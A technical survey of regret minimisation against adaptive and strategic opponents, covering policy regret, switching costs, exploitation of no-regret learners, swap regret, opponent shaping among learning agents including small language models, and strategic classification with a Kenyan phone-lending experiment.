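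Arora, Dekel and Tewari study learners with *bandit feedback*, which see the loss of the action they took but not the losses other actions would have brought. They first show that no such learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. For any learner, let y be its most likely first action and p the probability of that action. The opponent imposes no loss in the first round. In every later round, it imposes a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while playing any other action throughout would have led to no loss. With two actions, p is at least ½, so over 10,000 rounds the policy regret is at least about 5,000. The external regret is zero, because the loss in a round never depends on the action taken in that round.

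A simpler, less contrived opponent does similar damage. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the opponent cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. The learner's first defection makes the opponent defect in the next round, and because the opponent's own last move is then always a defection, it never cooperates again. The opponent looks back only one round, but one action by the learner lowers every later payoff (a trap, in the terms of a later section). Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues make the general point that an early deviation can change what the opponents see and do long afterwards, even if each of them uses a strategy with finite memory. The relevant length of memory is therefore how long an action keeps affecting the learner's losses.

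### Holding each action for a block of rounds

If the opponent's memory is limited, sublinear policy regret is possible. An opponent is *m-memory-bounded* if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has m = 1. The method starts from an ordinary bandit algorithm whose external regret over n rounds is about √n, ignoring constants and the number of actions. It divides the T rounds into blocks of length b > m. At the start of each block, the algorithm chooses an action, the learner plays it b times, and the algorithm receives the average loss as if the block were a single round.

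The algorithm runs over T/b blocks, so its external regret is about √(T/b), measured in average loss per block. Each block contains b rounds, so the regret in actual losses is about b√(T/b) = √(bT).

External regret still compares the learner with one that switches to y for the current block only. But from round m + 1 of the block onwards, the opponent's memory contains nothing except y, and the loss is the same as if the learner had always played y. The two comparisons can differ only in the first m rounds of each block, by at most 1 per round. Over T/b blocks this adds up to mT/b at most. The policy regret is therefore at most about

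√(bT) + mT/b.

Longer blocks increase the first term, because the algorithm makes fewer choices and learns from fewer results. Shorter blocks increase the second, because more of the rounds follow a change of action. The terms are equal when b = m^(2/3) T^(1/3), which gives a total of 2m^(1/3) T^(2/3). A learner that doesn't know m can set b = T^(1/3) and get a total of (m + 1)T^(2/3), as long as b exceeds m. More generally, Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that the method turns external regret of order T^q into policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

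The effect on tit-for-tat appears at very short block lengths. The table shows how the learner's average payoff per round in a block depends on what it did in the previous block.

| Block length | Cooperate after cooperating | Defect after cooperating | Cooperate after defecting | Defect after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
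| 10 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

When the learner judges each round separately, defecting always looks better. When it judges rounds in blocks of three or more, cooperating looks better whatever the learner did before, and an algorithm that knows nothing about the opponent will learn to cooperate.

Using blocks slows learning. Over a million rounds with m = 1, the best block length is 100 and the bound is 20,000, compared with 1,000 for external regret. Reducing the average regret per round to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the √T rate and 8 million with blocks. Halving that average takes four times as many rounds at the √T rate and eight times as many with blocks.

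### Can a better method learn faster?

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether any method could beat T^(2/3). The answer came from work on switching costs, where the losses do not depend on the learner's past actions, except that each change of action adds 1. An opponent that remembers only one round can impose this penalty, so any lower bound for switching costs also applies to memory-bounded opponents in general.

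Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir proved in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) that for every learner with bandit feedback there are losses that force an expected regret of at least T^(2/3)/40. In their construction, the losses of two actions drift up and down together, so the learner can tell which action is better only by switching between them. If it switches about T^(2/3) times, the switching costs alone add up to about T^(2/3). If it switches much less often, it can't identify the better action and loses about T^(−1/3) per round, which also adds up to about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The losses in this construction could drift outside any fixed range. In *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved the bound for losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors, so no method with bandit feedback can improve on the power 2/3.

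*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since determined the logarithmic factor. For K actions and large T, the lowest achievable sum of regret and switching costs is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (log(T/K))^(2/3), so simple blocks do slightly worse than the optimum. Gan's method switches up to four times at random moments within each block and gives the most weight to losses observed close to a switch. This works because Gan's adversary fixes the losses in advance, so they don't react to the switch. Against tit-for-tat, the round just after a switch is the most misleading, so the improvement probably doesn't carry over to opponents that respond.

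Gan also cites methods with switching costs of order √T for learners that see every action's loss in each round. Switching costs are much more harmful when the learner must switch to learn the other actions' losses.

### When low policy regret rules out low external regret

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that sometimes no sequence of actions can achieve both low policy regret and low external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. In their example, the learner chooses 0 or 1, and its payoff depends on that action and the previous two. If the previous two were both 1, choosing 1 again gives a payoff of ½ and choosing 0 gives a payoff of 1. Otherwise the payoff is zero.

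Always playing 1 earns about T/2, which is the most the learner can earn. Inserting a 0 earns an extra ½ in that round, but the learner earns nothing in the next two. Yet the external regret of always playing 1 is also about T/2, because with the history held fixed, a 0 would have earned 1 in every round.

In this game, external regret is half the number of rounds that complete a run of three 1s, so a learner with low external regret must almost never play 1 three times in a row. Its best remaining strategy is to repeat 1, 1, 0, which earns 1 every third round, or about T/3 in total. Its policy regret is at least about T/6. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues overlook this pattern and give T/2 instead, but their conclusion holds because one of the two regrets must grow in proportion to T.

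They also show that the conflict disappears against opponents that use *stable* learning algorithms, whose action probabilities barely change when the last m moves they saw are different. Multiplicative weights, which works much like randomised weighted majority, is stable. With a suitable learning rate, it changes its probabilities by about 1/√T per round, so replacing m moves changes them by about m/√T. Over T rounds, the learner's policy regret exceeds its external regret by at most order m√T.

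This result depends on a weaker definition of policy regret, which replaces only the learner's last m moves. An opponent that uses multiplicative weights adds up everything it has seen, and it might have behaved quite differently if the learner had cooperated from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round, with low regret by either measure. Tit-for-tat is not stable, since changing one move reverses its reply. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues object that the stability assumption removes much of the opponent's ability to adapt.

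They propose a measure called *repeated policy regret*, which compares the learner with strategies that respond to the history and can change over time. Two players who both use tit-for-tat earn 0.6 per round and have low regret by this measure, although their external regret grows in proportion to T. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that sublinear regret against this stronger benchmark requires limits on how much the comparison strategy varies and on the memory of both sides. The problem is also non-convex, so a search by small improvements can get stuck, and one of their three algorithms assumes access to a solver for it.

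### Policies with many states

So far the learner has chosen among a few actions, but with many states there are far too many policies to try each in turn. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study this problem in *Markov games*, where both players act in a shared environment whose next state depends on what they do. Play consists of T episodes of H steps each. The opponent chooses how to play each episode in response to the learner's last m policies, including the current one. An opponent with m = 1 resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because it responds to the current policy and ignores earlier ones. If this opponent always plays its best response, policy regret measures the learner against the Stackelberg value, which is what the learner could obtain by committing to a policy first.

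Bounded memory is no longer enough, because if the opponent's rule for responding can change from episode to episode, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H, even if the opponent ignores the learner. A fixed rule removes that problem, but the opponent may still respond completely differently to two nearly identical policies, so the learner can't infer anything from one policy about the response to another. The policy regret is then at least of order T or the number of policies, whichever is smaller. With 20 states, two actions and 10 steps, there are 2^200 deterministic policies, or about 10^60.

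Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is *consistent*. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. With a longer memory, this condition applies to sequences of m policies. For m = 1, the learner in the example then needs to learn only 400 responses, one for each combination of step, state and action. Their algorithm for this case has policy regret of order √T, with factors that are polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps.

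Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, but this seems too generous to the assumption. A driver's best decision about whether to pull in ahead of a car depends on whether the car will brake a moment later. Two policies that agree now but differ at the next step can therefore call for different responses now. Drivers who have watched a car yield at junctions may also expect it to yield when lanes merge. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow approximate consistency, but the harm to the learner grows in proportion to both T and the size of the deviation.

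For longer memories, their algorithm keeps a shrinking set of promising policies and uses each one it tries for many episodes. After every switch, it discards the first m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts. The regret is still of order √T, but the bound is worse if some situations occur very rarely, since the learner has few chances to see how the opponent responds in them.

A rate of √T is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound for switching costs because the opponent's rule is now fixed and follows a known pattern. In the switching-cost problem, the losses drift, so the learner has to keep returning to alternatives to compare them. When the rule never changes, old observations stay useful and the learner needs few switches.

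### When the learner sees only part of the state

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to learners that can't observe the full state. The opponent follows a fixed rule based on the last m policies, and its response must vary smoothly with the learner's behaviour as the opponent sees it. The learner's observations over a short window must also be informative enough to tell different models of the world apart. The guarantee assumes that the models the learner considers include the true world and the opponent's true response rule (realizability). The block method needs no model of the opponent beyond a limit on its memory.

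At each stage, the algorithm considers all the models that fit the data well and chooses the policy with the highest value under any of them. It plays that policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes, discards the results, and then collects data for up to a set number of episodes, which doubles at each stage (2, 4, 8 and so on). After every data-collection episode, it ends the stage early if the data contradict the model it used to choose the policy. Arora shows that without this check, a learner could stay with a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of all T episodes.

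Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order H√(βdT) + mH log T. Here d is the *Eluder dimension*, which roughly measures how many policies the learner may have to try before their results determine what the others would do, and β reflects the statistical uncertainty about the model. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dT), so the rate is optimal in T and d, though perhaps not in H and m. The lower bound uses an opponent that always plays the same action, so it reflects only the difficulty of finding the best policy and doesn't show how much an opponent's memory must add to the regret.

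A variant covers opponents whose memory fades gradually. If the influence of past policies is multiplied by γ in each episode, the warm-up must last about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. For T = 10,000, that is about 100 episodes when γ = 0.9 and about 1,000 when γ = 0.99. These results concern how much data a learner needs, not how much computation. Arora notes that planning under partial observation is computationally intractable in general, even when the model is known.

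### How long to hold a policy

These results imply that a real-world trial of a policy should last longer than others take to respond, and that results from before they respond deserve little weight. Judging too early also biases the trial towards actions that benefit from expectations others formed earlier. For example, a learner's first defection against tit-for-tat is rewarded only because the learner cooperated before.

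Waiting for other agents to adjust reduces the number of policies a designer can compare. Suppose drivers in a city take three months to adjust to a new kind of car. If the company discards the data from those months and measures for three more, it can test two policies a year, and half of its driving produces no evidence about long-run effects. It could test different policies in different cities at the same time, as long as drivers in each city respond only to the cars they meet there.

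Nobody is likely to know the true memory of other drivers, so the company has to guess it. Guessing too high raises the block bound much less than guessing too low. If the true memory is 1 and the learner chooses its block length for a memory of 8, the bound rises from 2T^(2/3) to 2.25T^(2/3), or by about 12%. If the true memory is 8 and the learner plans for 1, the bound more than doubles, from 4T^(2/3) to 9T^(2/3). The guarantee doesn't apply if the blocks are no longer than the memory, and the learner may then settle on defecting.

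Longer trials also prolong the harm from a bad policy. A check like Arora's can end a trial once the results contradict the model, but it can't detect a reaction that hasn't happened yet. A company that relies only on such a check may keep an exploitable policy on the road until other drivers have learned to exploit it.

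## An opponent that exploits the learning rule

Tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule and doesn't try to influence what the learner learns. An opponent that knows how the learner updates can predict what each move will teach it and choose moves for that effect. A spammer does this by sending harmless messages from a new address until the filter classifies mail from that address as safe.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much such an opponent, which they call the *optimizer*, can gain. The optimizer plays the same game against the learner for T rounds, knows both players' payoffs and tries to maximize its own total payoff. The learner uses a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning that its external regret grows more slowly than T.

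### What the optimizer can secure

Suppose the optimizer had to announce its probabilities for each action before the game, and the learner then gave its best reply, breaking ties in the optimizer's favour. The most the optimizer could get per round this way is its *Stackelberg value*, V. V is never lower than what the optimizer gets in a Nash equilibrium, and is often higher.

In Deng and colleagues' main example, the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

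| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, for a payoff of 2. But if it announces Bottom with a probability above ½, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If the probability is ½ or less, none of the learner's three replies gives the optimizer more than 0 on average. It can get 0 by always playing Top, so V is 0.

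The optimizer can earn close to V per round against any no-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg mix in every round. The main complication is that the learner may break ties the wrong way, so the optimizer adjusts its mix slightly to make the reply it wants strictly the best, say by 0.02 per round. A learner with a total regret of R can then give other replies in at most R/0.02 = 50R rounds. Since R grows more slowly than T, these rounds become a negligible share of the game. The argument requires that the learner have no weakly dominated action, which is one that some mix of its other actions always does at least as well as.

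### Beating the Stackelberg value

The optimizer can earn more than V against some no-regret learners by changing its behaviour partway through. Many standard algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning roughly that they play whichever action would have earned the most so far. More precisely, if one action's total payoff so far is more than γT behind another's, the algorithm plays the worse action with probability at most γ, and γ goes to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and EXP3, its version for bandit feedback, are both mean-based.

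Suppose the example game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. For simplicity, suppose also that the learner starts with Left and then always plays the action that would have earned the most so far, choosing Right if Left and Right tie. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action | Optimizer's total |
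|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501 | 49 | −499 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 551 | −1 | −449 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) | 900 |

The optimizer gets nothing in the first half, but Mid's total falls to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes the learner's best reply, but its total takes 500 rounds to return to 0. The learner stays with Left at first and then moves to Right, which gives the optimizer 2 in each of the last 450 rounds. The optimizer averages 0.9 per round, although V is 0. Replacing 0.1 with smaller numbers brings the average closer to 1. The optimizer must know when the game ends for this plan to work, because one more round of Bottom would give Mid the highest total.

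The learner's external regret, the usual measure of its mistakes, is zero because no single action played in every round would have earned more. The learner earned 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 from Left in the next 50 rounds, and earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450.

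Real mean-based algorithms shift their probabilities gradually, but this delay reduces the optimizer's gain by only a vanishing share. Because such a learner's next action depends almost entirely on its running totals, the optimizer can treat those totals as a position that its own moves change. Deng and colleagues show that finding the best plan fixed in advance is a control problem whose dimension is one less than the learner's number of actions. They could not solve it in general and left open whether an exact solution is computable.

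This line of research began with auctions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a 2018 result by Braverman and co-authors that a seller can extract the entire surplus of a buyer who uses a mean-based bidding algorithm, leaving her no better off than if she had stayed away.

### Swap regret

In each of the last 450 rounds of the example, the learner played Right against Bottom. Playing Mid in those rounds would have earned it 450 more. External regret doesn't capture this loss because it compares the learner's payoff only with the payoff from playing one action throughout the game, and Mid did badly in the first half.

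*Swap regret* compares the learner with the best rule of the form "whenever I played a, I should have played b", where b can depend on a. Here the best rule replaces Right with Mid and leaves Left alone, so the learner's swap regret is 450. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, no optimizer can earn more than V per round in the long run.

Hartline's version of the proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played b, the optimizer played some average mix of actions. If the learner's average regret in those rounds for not having played something else is ρ, then b was within ρ of the best reply to that mix. If ρ is zero, the optimizer could have announced this mix and received b as a best reply, so by definition it earned at most V. If ρ is positive, it earned at most V + Cρ, where C is a constant that depends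 on the game. Averaging over the learner's actions shows that the optimizer earned at most V + Cr per round, where r is the learner's swap regret per round.

Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect the learner in two common cases. In a constant-sum game such as matching pennies, the optimizer can gain only at the learner's expense, and low external regret already limits the learner's losses. If the learner has only two actions, the only swaps are "always the first", "always the second" and exchanging the two. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so it is small whenever they are, and manipulation of the kind in the example therefore needs a third action.

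Blum and Mansour's standard construction builds a learner with low swap regret from ordinary no-regret algorithms. The learner runs one copy of an ordinary algorithm for each of its K actions. The copy for Right receives each round's payoffs scaled by the probability that the learner plays Right, and it recommends what to play instead. The learner then chooses probabilities that stay the same when each action is replaced by its copy's recommendation. Since each copy has low regret, no replacement for any single action would have helped much.

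In the example, the copy for Left recommends Right after about 550 rounds. The copy for Right has no record of the first half, so after a few rounds it recommends Mid, which does better against Bottom. The copy for Mid also recommends Mid. Mid is then the only stable choice, and the optimizer loses 2 per round for most of the remaining game.

### What the optimizer needs to know

So far the optimizer has known the learner's payoffs, so it could compute its Stackelberg strategy quickly by solving a few small linear programs. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, studied an optimizer that has to discover the strategy by playing. It can try a mix, wait until the learner settles on a reply, and then try another. Against no-regret learners in general, the number of rounds this takes may grow exponentially with the number of mixes the optimizer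 has to test. If the learner has low regret over every stretch of rounds, as online gradient descent does, the optimizer needs only polynomially many rounds.

Brown and colleagues also describe games in which the optimizer can find its Stackelberg strategy in polynomial time against any learner with low swap regret, but needs exponential time against a mean-based learner. This is probably because a mean-based learner responds to its whole history. After 1,000 rounds of one mix of actions, the optimizer may have to play another for about 1,000 rounds to change the learner's reply, then a third for about 2,000, and so on. This slow response makes mean-based learners easy to mislead, but it also means the optimizer takes longer to discover their preferences.

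Steering may fail if the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games with the same payoffs for the optimizer but different payoffs for the learner. For any method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The optimizer can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues show this for a learner with two actions whose updates always raise its payoff, and for one that uses stochastic mirror ascent (a common gradient method) with known settings. The optimizer first estimates the learner's payoffs, then commits to a mixed strategy that leaves a margin for error.

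*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) finds that facing several learners can also prevent the optimizer from reaching its Stackelberg value. In one example, two learners choose A or B and each earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The optimizer has only one action. It earns 0 when they match, 1 if the first learner plays A and the second B, and −1 if they play the reverse. In every Nash equilibrium between the learners, the optimizer averages 0. But two learners with no swap regret can cycle through AA, BB and BA, which gives the optimizer an average of −1/3 per round.

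This cycle is a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another. D'Andrea proves that the optimizer can still secure nearly the value it would get by committing to a mix if the learners replied with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. His examples show that learners can coordinate in ways that hurt the optimizer. But the optimizer in these examples has no choice to make, so they don't show that a group of learners is hard to steer when the optimizer has options.

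### When players hold private information or move in sequence

Low swap regret is no longer a clear standard when a player's strategy is a plan with several parts. In a Bayesian game such as an auction, a bidder knows what the item is worth to her when she bids, so her strategy needs a bid for each possible value. In an extensive-form game such as poker, a player's strategy needs an action for every situation she may reach.

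Suppose an item may be worth a little or a lot to a bidder, and she bids high half the time in either case. She might be mixing "always bid high" with "always bid low", or "bid high only on high-value items" with "bid high only on low-value items". Both mixtures give the same probabilities in each case, but a rule such as "whenever I planned to bid high on everything, I should have bid low" applies only to the first. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have proposed several definitions of swap regret for these games. The definitions known to prevent manipulation seemed too hard to minimise, and it was unclear how well those with efficient algorithms protected the learner.

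Their own measure, *profile swap regret*, starts from the average joint behaviour of both players over the whole game. It splits this average into parts in which the two players act independently, and calculates how much the learner could have gained by playing its best reply in each part. Of the many possible splits, it uses the one that gives the learner the least regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that an algorithm resists manipulation in these games if and only if its profile swap regret grows more slowly than T.

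Calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in general. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues nevertheless give an efficient algorithm that keeps the regret to order √T. An auditor may therefore be unable to check from the record alone whether a learner met the standard, even if its designer can prove that it will. The result assumes that the learner sees the opponent's actions. A learner that sees only the payoffs its own options would have given needs to meet a stricter standard.

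### People and trained agents as optimizers

These theorems assume an optimizer that can calculate a good plan, but can people find such plans for themselves? In *Rage Against the Machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) had people play an online duopoly game against computers that followed various learning rules. Participants chose how much to produce, without knowing which rule they faced. Many tried to influence the computer's later choices, and every rule proved exploitable except imitation. If a computer learns to reply to a large output by producing less, a participant can push it into the role of follower. A computer that copies the more successful firm tends to match the larger output, because the firm that sells more earns more as long as the price exceeds the cost.

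AI researchers use the term *opponent shaping* for deliberately influencing how another agent learns. It began in 2018 with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an algorithm by Foerster and co-authors. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do better against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent predicts the opponent's next update, including how its own policy affects that update, and adjusts its policy to do better against the updated opponent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that independently trained agents kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA agents, to the researchers' surprise, learned tit-for-tat.

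LOLA works only if the opponent's learning rule is known, and it looks only one update ahead. A 2022 successor, M-FOS, avoids both limits by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this approach to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, and each chose its action by producing a single token. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of a trial, after playing against the learner as it changed. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes.

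After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round over five training runs, or ten for the pairs of ordinary learners in chicken and the stag hunt.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
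| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The shaper learned to go straight while its opponent learned to swerve. The shaper's 2.98 is about what it could have secured by committing in advance, which fits the theory of Deng and colleagues. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare. The shaper led its opponent to hunt stag with it in every run.

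The other two results exceed what any optimizer could achieve against a true no-regret learner. Both games have only two actions, so the limit of V applies. V is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always the learner's best reply, and 0 in matching pennies. The shaper's opponent averaged 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gave it no such guarantee in practice. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then let it fall almost to zero. Giving an agent the extra information without the shaper's training did not have this effect. The experiment used a single small model, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models are easier or harder to exploit.

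Being exploitable can also lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to infer its strategy during play and adapt to it. To test the effect of this adaptation, the researchers trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies and then froze it. A new agent that trained against the frozen one learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

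Agents trained on the full mix of opponents also came to cooperate. They ended up defecting if they trained only against other learners or received their opponent's identity or strategy at the start. To cooperate, the agents seem to have needed practice adapting to unknown opponents, which also made them exploitable. The result comes from one game, though, and an extorting agent does not have to be trained further after it meets a weaker one.

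More capable models don't reliably do better against an opponent that models their learning. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models as seekers and hiders against such an opponent. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version did worse, at −13.0 and −16.1. Asking models for more reasoning effort didn't consistently help either.

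### The price of resisting manipulation

These results favour an algorithm that keeps swap regret low if the system has more than two actions and will face strategic opponents. In auctions and sequential games, they favour one that keeps profile swap regret low. Testing the system against opponents that ignore its learning rule would not reveal the problem, since the learner in the example had no external regret.

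The standard construction needs K copies of the base algorithm and has to solve for stable probabilities in every round. It also learns more slowly. Hartline's upper bounds on regret per round are 2√(ln K/T) for external regret and 2√(K ln K/T) for swap regret, assuming that payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the learner sees the payoff every action would have given. With 10 actions, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 92,000 rounds for external regret and 921,000 for swap regret. With 100 actions, the figures are about 184,000 and 18.4 million.

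With newer methods, the number of rounds needed grows much more slowly with the number of actions, K. According to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), they need roughly (log K)^(1/ε) rounds to reach a swap regret of ε per round, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. This helps when K is enormous and a larger ε is acceptable. But halving ε roughly squares the number of rounds, whereas it only quadruples them in the standard construction.

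Even a small swap regret may leave room for manipulation, because the constant C in Hartline's proof can be very large. The protection is weakest when the learner's choice barely affects its own payoff but greatly affects the optimizer's. In one of his games, the optimizer earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount δ if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. V is 0 because the learner's best reply to Up is Right. But the learner loses so little by playing Left that the optimizer can gain r/δ per round from a learner with a swap regret of r, if r is at most δ. If δ is 0.01, the swap regret has to fall to 0.001 to limit the optimizer's possible gain to 0.1. For a learner tuned to payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound above guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds.

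Low swap regret also limits only what the optimizer gains, so the learner may still do badly. The optimizer can still commit to its Stackelberg strategy, leaving the learner to respond as well as it can. Brown and colleagues consider two players who both use algorithms with low swap regret. They show that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises), at least one player could earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. A company that deploys a learner with low swap regret therefore gives its competitors a reason to deploy optimizers.

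Minimising swap regret has a further drawback when the opponent would reward cooperation, because the learner will still defect against tit-for-tat, as one that minimises external regret does. Minimising policy regret would favour cooperating with tit-for-tat, but an algorithm that tries cooperation for long blocks of rounds gives an optimizer time to exploit each trial. The designer has to judge which kind of opponent is more likely.

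## People who respond to a deployed classifier or forecast

Most people who face a deployed model adjust to how it treats them, without any long-term plan to manipulate how it learns. A loan applicant changes how she uses her phone, and a depositor who reads a forecast that his bank may fail withdraws his savings. Few of them care what the model learns, but together their reactions produce the data on which its operator will train the next version.

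### Applicants who know the scoring rule

*Strategic classification* studies people who change their features to get a better decision. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes the standard model as a Stackelberg game. The decision-maker announces a rule, and each person then chooses the features that maximise the value of the decision minus the cost of the change.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and only those who score at least 50 before they try to raise it will repay. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and raising the score costs $10 per point without improving the ability to repay. If the bank sets the threshold at 50, everyone who starts above 40 will reach it, including some who won't repay. If the bank raises the threshold to 60, only people who start above 50 will find it worth reaching. The bank then lends to the right people, but creditworthy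 applicants who start between 50 and 60 must spend up to $100 each to qualify.

The correction fails if applicants differ in ways the bank can't see. Suppose half of them can't change their scores. A threshold of 60 turns away those applicants if they score between 50 and 60, while a threshold of 50 admits manipulators whose true scores are between 40 and 50. At any threshold from 50 to 60, the two kinds of error add up to 5% of all applicants.

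Hardt and co-authors introduced the problem in a 2016 paper, where they assumed that everyone has the same costs for changing their features. As Podimata recounts, they showed how to compute nearly optimal classifiers efficiently if the cost of a change is the difference between two fixed amounts, one for the old features and one for the new. They also proved that learning a good classifier can be impossible under more general costs.

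Some responses to a classifier are worth encouraging. Podimata contrasts a student who switches schools to improve her class rank with one who studies harder. Both respond to the admission rule, but only the second becomes a better candidate. A rule designed to resist every response would also discourage studying harder.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya use data about how applicants use their phones to decide on small loans. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then took $30,000 in one day. Lenders usually defend themselves by keeping their decision rules secret and retraining them. Björkegren and his co-authors built a rule that anticipates manipulation and tested it on people with money at stake.

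In one model, changing a behaviour by Δ from its natural level costs a person ½cΔ². If the rule pays β per unit of that behaviour, the person gains βΔ − ½cΔ², which is largest at Δ = β/c. A standard rule minimises squared error on natural behaviour, whereas the *strategy-robust* rule minimises it on the behaviour the model predicts once people know the rule.

To estimate c for each behaviour, the researchers had 1,557 people in Nairobi install an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use. Participants had no task in some weeks, and in others the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The estimates were 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of one cent per action would therefore bring about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

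If everyone responded equally, the rule could subtract the expected shift, but hidden differences between people prevent this, as in the bank example. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The robust rule therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. For guessing income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted only 0.107. The reward for an outgoing call fell much less, from 0.625 cents to 0.542.

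In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Which rule applied was random, as was whether participants saw its formula. The error is the difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristic. The table shows the root mean squared error in dollars, pooled over all characteristics.

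| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour without incentives | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed, predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Formula disclosed, observed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%, but switching to the robust rule limited the increase to 9.3%. For income alone, the difference between the rules was not statistically significant (p = 0.495).

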